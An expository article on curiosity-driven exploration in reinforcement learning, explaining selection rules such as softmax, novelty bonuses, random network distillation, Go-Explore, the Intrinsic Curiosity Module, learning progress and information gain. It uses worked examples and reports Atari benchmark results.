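# Curiosity-driven action selection in artificial agents and how selection rules shape exploration

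## How an agent's rule for choosing actions shows up in its behaviour

An artificial agent is a program that repeatedly acts and observes the result, such as software playing a video game, a controller moving a robot arm or a language model working through a problem. At each step it chooses among several actions, and the criterion it uses to rank them is its selection rule. Some rules favour the actions that have earned the most reward so far. Others favour actions the agent has rarely tried, or ones whose results it predicts badly, and researchers usually call these agents curious. The word comes from the psychology of people and animals, and it implies that inquisitive-looking behaviour comes from a wish to find something out. In a simple agent, researchers can check this assumption by reading the selection rule, because a person wrote it.

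### The reinforcement-learning loop

Most work on selection rules is in reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent with an internal state that summarises what it has observed so far. The agent's policy maps that state to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each action. The environment responds with a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the cycle repeats. The agent also receives rewards, which are numbers that score an action in a given state. Its objective is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of rewards from that state onward.

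An action's value includes the later rewards it is expected to lead to, not just its immediate reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an early backgammon move that earns no immediate reward but has a high value because it sets up a much later advance that wins the game. Many systems also discount later rewards, which means they give them less weight. Agents rarely know true values, so they estimate them from past results. The estimate for an action is called its learned value.

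An agent that always takes the action with the highest learned value exploits what it has already found. But its estimates depend on the trials behind them, and an action with a low estimate may have had unlucky early results. To explore, the agent takes some other action for what it may reveal, giving up the reward that the highest-valued action would probably have brought. The crudest way to mix the two is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but picks at random with some small probability. A 1996 survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, objects that the random pick is as likely to land on a clearly hopeless action as on a promising one.

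The softmax rule, or Boltzmann exploration, meets that objection by grading the probabilities according to the scores:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

Here Q(a) is the score of action a, the sum runs over every available action b, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The agent divides each score by τ, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) traces the idea to an axiom of choice that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. As τ approaches zero, the agent always takes the top-scoring action, and as τ grows without limit, it picks uniformly at random.

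*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates the range between those limits with four options whose average returns are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.1, softmax gives the best option 64% of the choices and the worst 3%. At a temperature of 1, with the same estimates, the shares are 29% and 21%. The odds between two options depend only on the difference between their scores divided by the temperature, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that analysts of human choice experiments very often use softmax, as do algorithms that infer rewards from observed behaviour. In such data, a strong preference and a low temperature can produce the same pattern of choices.

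The scores in the formula can be learned values, but an engineer can also use a measure of novelty, a measure of recent improvement, or a weighted sum of several such measures.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

Extrinsic reward comes with the task, such as points in a game or credit for a correct answer. The agent computes intrinsic reward from its own experience, for example as a bonus for reaching a state it has seldom visited. The learning algorithm handles both in the same way. Barto makes this the starting point for the approach, arguing that an algorithm that learns to collect game points will learn just as readily to collect novelty bonuses, so building a curious agent means deciding what should generate the reward signal. Many curious agents are therefore ordinary reward maximisers with an extra term in the reward.

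Designers add a curiosity term mainly because extrinsic reward can be too rare to learn from. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes an experiment that Forestier and colleagues published in 2017. A humanoid robot sat among objects, with a ball out of its reach. Pushing a joystick moved a toy crane, and the crane could push the ball. If an engineer rewarded the robot only when the ball moved, the reward would almost always be zero, because most random arm movements never touch the joystick. A learner that improves by comparing larger rewards with smaller ones would then have almost nothing to compare. Oudeyer judges that random trial would have taken prohibitively long. Forestier and colleagues instead let the robot set its own goals, such as moving its hand in some direction, and spend its time on the goals where it was improving fastest. It worked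 on its hand first and hit the joystick by accident. Practice with the joystick then led it to the crane, and within a few hours it could move the ball, though nobody had singled out that skill for it to learn.

Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In 2008 Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warned against confusing "intrinsic" with "internal". A child who does homework to get the job he dreams of has an internal reason, but his motivation is extrinsic because he is working for a separate outcome. They call a reward intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it saw, regardless of what the signals mean. By this test, a bonus for surprising sensor readings is intrinsic, but a bonus for a full battery is not, even if the robot computes it on board. Barto doubts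 that there is any clear boundary. In his evolutionary account, activities range from those that serve survival directly, such as eating, to those that serve it indirectly and uncertainly, such as play.

### From the psychology of curiosity to curious machines

Barto begins with the drive theory of Clark Hull, an American psychologist who in the 1940s traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger, or to things an animal had learned to associate with meeting them. The theory did not explain exploration well. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward, and other researchers found that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating.

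Daniel Berlyne, the psychologist whose work most shaped the later computer models, proposed that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity attract animals in their own right, and that moderate amounts attract them most. A 1957 runway experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise supports this idea. They let rats run in a figure of eight with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. The horizontal stripes look nearly constant to a running rat, while the vertical ones keep changing. Rats that first favoured the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the busier one, and rats that started in the busier loop rarely switched. On this view, an animal's interests change as it learns.

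Berlyne also separated specific exploration, which aims to learn a particular thing, from diversive exploration, which relieves boredom. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* that he thought diversive exploration had motives "quite different from curiosity". They also argue that existing machine methods miss much of specific exploration, including how a person's curiosity about a question stops once they have the answer.

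Jürgen Schmidhuber implemented the idea in working programs, the first of which he dates to 1990 (Schmidhuber, 2010). In that version, a controller received reward in proportion to the errors of a world model, a second module that predicted what the environment would do next. As the model learned a situation, its errors and the reward fell, and the controller moved on to other situations, which Schmidhuber described as boredom. In a partly random environment, some errors never shrink, so the controller keeps returning to events from which it can learn nothing. This failure is now known as the noisy-TV problem.

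Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, repaired the 1990 design by rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead of prediction error. He defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". An additional module learned to estimate how reliable the world model's predictions were. At each step the agent received any external reward plus the latest change in that estimate, and it used Q-learning, a standard algorithm, to learn the values of actions from this combined reward. In a simulated world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. The tenfold figure is the best case from one small world, but the 1990 and 1991 designs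 already show that rewarding error produces different behaviour from rewarding a reduction in error, a distinction that still divides the field.

By 2008 Oudeyer and Kaplan had sorted most designs for curiosity-driven agents into two families. Knowledge-based motivation depends on how the agent's predictions compare with what it observes. Competence-based motivation depends on how the goals it sets itself compare with what it achieves. Oudeyer and Kaplan take the second idea from Robert White, who argued in 1959 that animals have a basic need to deal effectively with their surroundings. Good prediction doesn't guarantee control, since someone may forecast the weather well and have no influence on it. Barto favours competence and holds that prediction is useful because it serves control. He notes that Schmidhuber would say control is useful because it serves prediction, and leaves the question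 open. Learning progress can be measured in both families, as a falling prediction error in the first and a rising success rate in the second.

### Four buttons, four characters

Suppose an agent has four buttons and a record of 66 presses. A successful press gives a fixed reward, a failed press gives nothing, and no press affects the next, so the learned value of a button is its success rate times its reward. Button A gives a reward of 1 and has succeeded in 48 of 50 presses, including the last eight. Button B gives a reward of 3 and has been pressed eight times, with two successes in the first four presses and two in the last four. Button C gives a reward of 1 and has also been pressed eight times, with one success in the first four presses and three in the last four. The agent has never pressed button D and gives it a starting value of 0. Learning progress here means a button's success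 rate over its last four presses minus its success rate over the four before.

| Button | Presses so far | Expected success | Learned value | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | **0.96** | 0.96 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0.50 | **1.50** | 0 |
| C | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **+0.50** |
| D | **0** | no data | 0 (assumed) | no data |

Suppose four agents have copies of this record and differ only in their selection rule, and each presses its top-ranked button. The agent that ranks by expected success presses A, the one that ranks by learned value presses B, the one that ranks by learning progress presses C, and the one that ranks by novelty, here the lowest count, presses D. An observer who sees only the presses will probably describe the first agent as cautious because it sticks to what works, and the second as a gambler because it passes up a near-certain reward for one with even odds. The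 third will seem like a keen student practising something it has half mastered, and the fourth will seem curious. Yet all four have had the same experience, and a programmer could turn any one of them into any other by changing the column it sorts on.

The character descriptions also fail under small changes. If A's reward fell to a hundredth of its original value, the "cautious" agent would keep pressing A, because its ranking ignores reward. If B's reward fell from 3 to 1.90, B's learned value would drop to 0.95, just below A's, and the "gambler" would switch to the safe button, although it has no attitude to risk. If C succeeded on every further press, the progress measured on C would fall to zero within eight presses, and the keen student would seem to have lost interest. The curious agent will press D until D's count matches those of B and C, then rotate among the three until each has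 reached 50. This takes 134 presses, during which it never presses A, so an observer who started watching halfway through might conclude that it dislikes the most reliable button.

Each of these is an apparent preference, meaning a regular pattern in an agent's choices that an observer reads as a liking, whatever its cause. The term does not imply that the observer is wrong. The second agent does consistently rank B above A as long as the payments don't change. But its presses alone are not enough evidence that it likes risk, and inferring motives from choices is a separate problem.

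Apparent exploration is varied or novelty-seeking behaviour, whether or not it gathers useful information. An agent can show it without any novelty term. If the learned-value agent uses a softmax instead of a strict ranking, then at a temperature of 1 it presses B 46% of the time, A 27%, C 17% and D, which it has never tried, 10%. D's share comes entirely from its score of 0, so a button that the agent had pressed a thousand times without a payment would also get 10%. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) classes both softmax and epsilon-greedy exploration as undirected because neither takes account of how uncertain the agent's estimates are. Undirected variety can still lead the agent to something good. One lucky press might reveal that D pays 10, and *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* observes that such simple rules often do surprisingly well in practice, sometimes better than more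 elaborate ones.

A rule that targets novelty does not guarantee useful information either. If D is broken and never gives a reward, a dozen failures make this almost certain, but the count-based agent will still press D 38 more times before it presses A again.

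## Novelty bonuses, which favour what has been seen least

The count-based agent in the four-button example ignores reward, so a broken button can keep it busy for dozens of presses. Most practical novelty rules avoid this by adding a bonus to the reward and shrinking the bonus as the agent's count rises. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, start from a form that Strehl and Littman published in 2008:

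bonus = β ÷ √N

The bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given state or, in simpler versions, visited the state. The designer chooses β, a positive number that sets how much novelty is worth relative to the task's reward. The bonus is β when N is 1, half of β when N is 4, and a tenth of β when N is 100. The formula uses a square root because the likely error in an average of N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus roughly tracks how wrong the agent's estimate could still be.

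Suppose the agent with the four buttons adds this bonus to each learned value, with β set to 1. It tries button D first, because an untried button has an unlimited bonus. If D fails, its total is 0 + 1 = 1, while B's is 1.50 + 0.35 = 1.85, so the agent goes back to B after pressing D once. With β set to 10, D has to fail four times before B has the higher total.

In a game with many steps, the bonus also raises the learned values of the actions that lead to it, so an agent will cross several familiar rooms to reach an unfamiliar one. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus falling as fast as 1/N fades too early to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. When Bellemare's group tested both versions on 60 games, agents with a 1/√N bonus scored better after long training than agents with a 1/N bonus.

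### Counting screens that almost never repeat

Those tests used games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, run in a simulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. The agent sees the screen as an image of 210 by 160 pixels. If a car has moved slightly or a clock has ticked, the image is new and its count is zero. Almost every screen earns the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't guide the agent's exploration.

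Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which treats similar screens as partly the same. It relies on a density model, a program that assigns a probability to any screen on the basis of the screens it has processed so far. Theirs shrank each screen to a small grey image and predicted each pixel from its neighbours. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It computes the probability ρ that the model gives the current screen.
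2. It trains the model once on that screen and computes the new probability, ρ′.
3. It finds the count that would explain the change. If the screen had appeared N times in n observations, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations gives N = ρ(1 − ρ′) ÷ (ρ′ − ρ).

If training on a screen raises its probability from 0.0200 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is about 2, as it would be for a screen that had appeared twice in 100 observations. If the probability rises only to 0.0210, the pseudo-count is about 20, even if that exact image has never appeared before. A small rise means the model had already learned most of what the screen contains.

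Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which the chicken had occupied far more often. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, but for a novelty bonus it mainly matters that they rank positions in the right order.

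The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) explains that the agent earns points only when it finds an object or reaches an exit, so random play gives it almost nothing to learn from. After 50 million frames (screen images), an agent without the bonus had seen two rooms and an agent with it had seen 15. By 100 million frames, the agent with the bonus averaged 3,439 points, and one run consistently reached 6,600. Both agents used a modified learning target, which mixed in the total reward that followed each action. Without that change, the agent with the bonus still explored more but its score soon deteriorated, which suggests that the bonus accounts for the wider exploration better than for the higher score.

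### Random network distillation

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the simple image model with a stronger one, but the theory still placed conditions on how the model learned. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) does without a density model and uses two neural networks instead. The first, the target, turns each screen into a list of numbers using random weights that never change. The second, the predictor, is trained on the screens the agent visits to output the same list. The bonus is the squared distance between the two lists.

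The target's numbers have no meaning, but the predictor's error in matching them is still useful. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar screen. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor mostly on handwritten zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit they included, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of it. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor never has to guess a random outcome, as a world model may have to when it forecasts what will happen next.

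In the first experiments, agents trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* without the game score consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. They did better when the expected sum of bonuses continued past "game over". An agent that dies then loses only the time it takes to replay a familiar opening, so a risky jump towards a new room can be worthwhile.

With the game score added, the agent averaged 8,152 points after 1.97 billion frames. The same learner without a bonus averaged 2,497, and human players average 4,753. In other games with rare rewards, the bonus raised the score on *Venture* from 0 to 1,859 but made little difference on *Solaris*, and the agent earned no points on *Pitfall!*.

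Even on its best game the agent rarely finished the first level. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last two doors stand in a row, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus was too small to make the agent save its keys, and concluded that the method handles short-term choices but not plans of this length.

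### Novelty over a lifetime and within an episode

Pseudo-counts and random network distillation both measure novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. Once a room has become familiar, the agent gets no bonus for going back, even if the room leads somewhere it has never been. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) added a second measure that covers only the current episode (one play of the game). The agent stores a summary of every screen in a memory that is cleared before each episode. It compares the current screen with the most similar entries and adds up the similarities to get an approximate count of how many times it has seen such a screen during the episode. The episodic bonus is roughly one divided by the square root of this count.

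The agent then multiplies the episodic bonus by a lifetime factor, which it computes by random network distillation and keeps between 1 and 5. Because the factor never drops below 1, the agent still earns a bonus the first time it enters a room in each episode, even if it has visited that room thousands of times before.

An agent whose novelty bonus never disappears might keep exploring instead of scoring points. Never Give Up therefore trains 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight on novelty, from 0 to 0.3. The final score comes from the policy with zero weight. On *Pong*, a simple game with a top score of 21, the full agent scored 19.6, while a version with a single novelty-seeking policy scored −9.4. On *Pitfall!*, where the full agent had to cross 14 rooms to reach its first reward, it averaged 8,400 points and explored an average of 46 rooms per episode.

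In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) added a controller that picks one of the 32 policies at the start of each episode, favouring those with high recent game scores and those it has seldom tried lately. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for the last, *Skiing*. Later work sharply reduced the number of frames needed. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 averages about 3,100 points on *Alien* after a billion frames, while a newer agent, MEME, averages about 41,000 after 200 million.

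### Returning to the frontier before exploring

A fading bonus can also leave an area half explored. Suppose an agent uses up the bonuses in the first part of a left-hand corridor, then explores a corridor on the right. When it has finished there, it can reach the unexplored end of the left corridor only through areas that no longer give a bonus, and it may have forgotten how to get there. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) call this detachment in *First return, then explore*. They also identify a related problem, derailment, in which random exploratory actions knock the agent off course as it returns to a promising place.

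Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, grouping similar screens into cells and storing the best route it has found to each cell. It repeatedly picks a promising cell, returns there by restoring a saved state of the simulator, takes random actions, and adds any new cells to the archive. Afterwards, a separate training phase turns the best routes into a policy that can work despite random disturbances.

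Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* using cells made by shrinking the screen image. It also beat the human average on all 11 games that Ecoffet and colleagues selected as unsolved or hard to explore. In a separate test, a simulated robot arm received a reward only for placing an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore found successful routes for all four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. An agent that used a count bonus over the same cells never found the reward, even with 50 times as much experience. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the archive, because Go-Explore could jump straight back to a saved state, while the other agent had to learn the way there. A robot outside a simulator would also have to learn the way, and Ecoffet and colleagues built a version of Go-Explore that returns using a learned policy.

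### The representation decides what counts as new

What counts as "seen least" depends on which differences between screens the designer decides matter. When Ecoffet and colleagues replaced the shrunken images with cells based on the agent's room, position, level and keys, the average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose from 43,791 to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

A poor representation can keep a novelty-seeking agent in one place. Never Give Up describes a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step, and where the only reward was the novelty bonus. An agent using random network distillation learned to avoid the walls, because touching them ended the episode, but it did not explore. Since the changing colours made every screen new, it could collect bonuses by stepping back and forth between two squares.

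Never Give Up produced its own summaries by training a network to infer, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent had taken between them. Wall colours don't help with this task, so the summaries ignored them. With these summaries, the agent followed each branch of the maze to its end and then backtracked, often for dozens of steps, to find an unexplored one. However, the summaries can miss an action whose effect takes several steps to appear.

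### Sixty games instead of one

By 2019 *Montezuma's Revenge* had become the standard showcase for novelty bonuses, but research groups had tested them with different learning algorithms and very different amounts of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, put the bonuses on an equal footing. They took one agent, Rainbow, trained it for 200 million frames per game, and changed only how it explored. They compared three novelty bonuses and one based on a world model's prediction error with epsilon-greedy choice. They also included noisy networks, which add learned random variation to the agent's own weights and use no bonus. Some of their average scores were:

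| Exploration method | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Gravitar* | *Space Invaders* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 780 | 1,999 | 4,172 |
| Pseudo-counts, simple density model | 5,028 | 1,442 | 2,229 |
| Pseudo-counts, neural density model | 4,652 | 1,338 | 4,218 |
| Random network distillation | 5,199 | 1,246 | 3,232 |
| Noisy networks | 2,435 | 1,338 | 9,719 |

The novelty bonuses clearly helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*, though the newer ones did little or no better than the oldest. On the six other games that researchers had classed as hard because rewards were rare, epsilon-greedy choice did about as well as any bonus, and better on *Gravitar*. Across all 60 games, the bonuses improved some scores and lowered others by about as much. Retuning two of the bonuses on five different games didn't change this. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except that random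 network distillation improved on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that better learning algorithms were already providing part of the bonus's benefit. Rainbow stores its experiences and replays the most informative ones more often, so it can learn from a rare event without seeking it out again. Their test was not entirely fair to random network distillation. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, that they left out techniques that had been critical to the method's original score.

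Results from the teams that built the newer agents are broadly consistent with the critique. The Never Give Up team added random network distillation to R2D2, a strong agent with no novelty bonus. The average score rose from about 2,300 to 10,400 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but fell from 32,500 to 19,500 on *Private Eye*, another game with rare rewards. The Agent57 team gave R2D2 a controller like Agent57's but no novelty bonus. This version of R2D2 beat the human benchmark on 54 of the 57 games and had a higher median score than Agent57. Novelty bonuses seem to be valuable in a few games where rewards are very hard to find, and risky in others.

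### Novelty methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still fixing weaknesses in the older bonuses. One is that an agent receives a novelty reward only after it arrives somewhere, so a place it has never visited may not attract it. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by using the errors of a group of networks to add a bonus directly to the estimated values of actions. Untried actions then start with high values. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies random network distillation so that the target's output varies around an average, which is meant to make the bonuses more consistent.

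*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) divides episodic bonuses, now a family of their own, into those that count visits and those that measure distance from earlier states. It describes counting as simple but computationally inefficient when observations are large and partly random. The paper still uses *Montezuma's Revenge* as a test. Count-style bonuses are also used to train language models, as in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025).

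*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a bonus changes what the agent is maximising and can therefore lead it to a worse policy. It describes a shift away from pure novelty towards methods in which the agent picks a goal, often at the edge of what it can already reach, and heads for it. Go-Explore, in which the agent returns to a chosen cell, is an early related method.

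### How novelty seeking looks from outside

The most visible effect of a working novelty bonus is wide coverage, with the agent passing through many rooms before it scores a point. Agents also appear to get bored. When Burda and colleagues trained agents without the game score, the agents picked up keys and other objects while this was new to them, but no longer did so reliably once it became repetitive, because the bonus had shrunk.

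An agent can also start taking unnecessary risks once it has learned to collect all the points within its reach. Burda and colleagues noticed that theirs would then jump back and forth over a moving skull, weave between laser gates, and step on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that dangerous positions keep earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and easy to die in, which makes them rare in the agent's experience.

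A novelty bonus can even lead an agent to avoid reward. The Agent57 team placed an agent in an empty room with a coin that gave one point and ended the episode. The policy that maximised game score took the shortest path to the coin. With a large novelty bonus, the best policy was to visit every square except the coin's, because touching the coin would prevent the agent from collecting further bonuses. If the episode had continued after the coin, both policies could have begun by picking it up.

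## Prediction error, learning progress and information gain

A novelty bonus depends on how often an agent has visited a state, whereas other selection rules depend on the predictions of the agent's world model. These rules can favour actions whose results the model predicts badly, actions whose results it is getting better at predicting, or actions whose results should reveal most about how the environment works. The rules often choose similarly when the same action always has the same effect, but they choose differently when some of what the agent observes is random.

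### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Schmidhuber's 1990 agent earned reward in proportion to its prediction error. This is hard to apply to images, as Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, illustrate with an agent watching leaves in a breeze. No practical model can forecast every pixel, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves don't affect it. Their solution, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, predicts a summary of the next image that leaves out such details. At each step it does the following:

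1. A neural network converts the images before and after an action into two lists of 288 numbers, the features.
2. An inverse model, which is another network, takes both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes also train the network that produces the features.
3. A forward model takes the earlier features and the action, and predicts the later features.
4. The agent receives an intrinsic reward of η/2 times the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, where η is a constant that the designer chooses.
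5. The networks train on the result. The inverse model's mistakes have a weight of 0.8 in the training objective and the forward model's a weight of 0.2.

The features tend to leave out the leaves, which don't help to identify the action, just as Never Give Up's summaries left out the changing wall colours.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze built from the shooting game *Doom*, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, a standard learning algorithm always found it with the module and never without it. From 350 steps away, the agent succeeded in two of three runs with the module and in none with a version of the module that predicted raw pixels. When the researchers covered 40% of the agent's view with random noise, the agent with the module still achieved a perfect score at the shorter distance, while the agent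 with the pixel version did much worse than it had without the noise.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with no reward except its own prediction error got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying kept it in the part of the level it could already predict. It then reached a pit that takes 15 to 20 exact key presses to cross. The agent never saw the far side, so prediction errors there could not reward it for crossing.

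The same dependence on fresh errors made extra training harmful on the third level. An agent trained only on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third. After extra curiosity training on the third level, its average fell to 98. The agent had reached an obstacle it couldn't pass and already predicted everything before that point well, so its policy decayed for lack of reward. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

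### Curious agents without a game score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They used the game score only to measure the results. They also removed the end-of-game signal, because an agent can learn to stay alive from that signal alone, and in many games survival brings points.

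Agents that used inverse-model features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents whose features came from a network with fixed random weights. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. With 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* running in parallel, an agent discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the simulator.

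According to Burda and colleagues, curiosity can make agents look as if they are trying to win these games. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, hitting bricks raises the intrinsic reward because a half-demolished wall forms patterns that are harder to predict. Losing the game restores the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times. The researchers suggest that game designers tend to arrange levels so that players see new things as they progress. Where that link is weak, the behaviour looks less purposeful, and on *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey* the curious agent did worse than random play.

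None of these games contained much randomness, so Burda and colleagues built a test that did. They used a nine-room maze with a reward only in the last room. Agents without curiosity never reached that room, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

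This is almost literally the noisy-TV problem, and inverse-model features did not solve it. They had worked against the random noise in the *Doom* maze because the agent could not control it. With a remote control, a change in the picture reveals which action the agent took, so the features can include information about the picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites the result as evidence that such features are vulnerable to noise that the agent itself triggers.

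### A fair coin

The problem doesn't go away with practice, because random outcomes stay surprising. Suppose an agent can keep flipping a fair coin, and its world model estimates the probability of heads from past flips. If the model gives an outcome a probability of p, the surprise when it happens is −log₂ p bits. Once the estimate has settled near one half, every flip brings about one bit of surprise. With a two-headed coin, the estimate would approach 1 and the surprise would fall toward zero.

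Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove a general version of this for a model that updates its beliefs perfectly:

expected surprise = expected information gain + entropy of the outcome under the true rules

Entropy is the average surprise that remains for an observer who knows exactly how the environment works. Information gain shrinks as the agent learns, but entropy doesn't, so an agent that seeks surprise ends up seeking randomness once it has learned what it can.

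Learning progress, by contrast, falls towards zero because each new flip improves the model less. If 50 of the first 100 flips were heads, the model estimates the probability of heads at 0.5, and another head raises the estimate to about 0.505. The updated model would have given that head a slightly higher probability, an improvement of about 0.01 nats. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.)

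To compute information gain, the agent needs a probability distribution over the coin's possible biases. After n flips, the width of that distribution is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The uncertainty in a bell-shaped distribution depends on the logarithm of its width, so the next flip reduces the uncertainty by about ½ ln((n + 1)/n) nats, or about 1/(2n) nats when n is large.

| Flips so far | Surprise of the next flip | Learning progress | Expected information gain |
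|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 nats (1 bit) | 0.01 nats | 0.005 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.69 nats | 0.001 nats | 0.0005 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.69 nats | 0.0001 nats | 0.00005 nats |

The information gain never reaches exactly zero, but after a few hundred flips almost anything else that the agent could learn about offers more.

### Learning progress

To turn learning progress into a reward, an agent has to measure whether its errors are falling. *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (2013) describes a version by Kaplan and Oudeyer that compares averages over time:

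learning progress = average error in an earlier period − average error in a later period

The agent gets no reward in situations that it has mastered or can't learn. However, moving from a complex situation to a simple one also lowers the average error, which counts as progress under the formula, so the agent can earn reward by switching back and forth. Keeping a separate average for each kind of situation prevents this, but the designer or a program then has to define the kinds.

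Averages over short periods are also noisy. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time and the model has already learned this. Each head then gives 0.32 bits of surprise and each tail gives 2.32. If the agent compares the average surprise over ten flips with the average over the next ten, the two will typically differ by about 0.36 bits, although there is nothing left to learn. With 1,000 flips in each period, the typical difference falls to 0.04 bits, but each comparison then requires 2,000 flips.

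Later methods reduce this noise by testing an old and a new version of the world model on the same observation, so that luck affects both errors. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020) discusses two ways to choose the old version. In δ-progress, it is a copy from δ training updates ago. In γ-progress, it is a trailing average of the model's weights, which the agent updates at every step:

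old weights ← γ × old weights + (1 − γ) × new weights

A study of simulated zebrafish, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), sets γ to 0.99, which makes the old version of the model an average over roughly the last hundred updates. Keeping this version takes modest extra memory and computation, since the agent only has to store a second set of weights and make a second prediction.

The harder problem is choosing how old a version of the model to compare against. If the old version is too recent, a difficult transition may show no measurable improvement, and the agent abandons it even though it could have learned it with more practice. If the version is too old, the measured progress overstates how much improvement is still to come. Learning progress also depends on the learner, because an agent whose world model is too small or trains too slowly will get the same zero reward from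 a learnable machine as from a coin.

### Information gain

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, reward an agent for the change in its beliefs. The agent holds a probability distribution over possible world models and updates it after each observation. Its total reward is:

total reward = extrinsic reward + η × D(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. To compute it, the agent takes the logarithm of each possible world model's new probability divided by its old one, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the new probability.

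Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the next flip is a tail, the probability that the coin is fair rises from one half to 1, and the agent gains one bit of information. If the flip is a head, that probability falls to one third, and the agent gains only 0.08 bits. Once a tail has shown that the coin is fair, further flips give no information gain, even though each still brings one bit of surprise.

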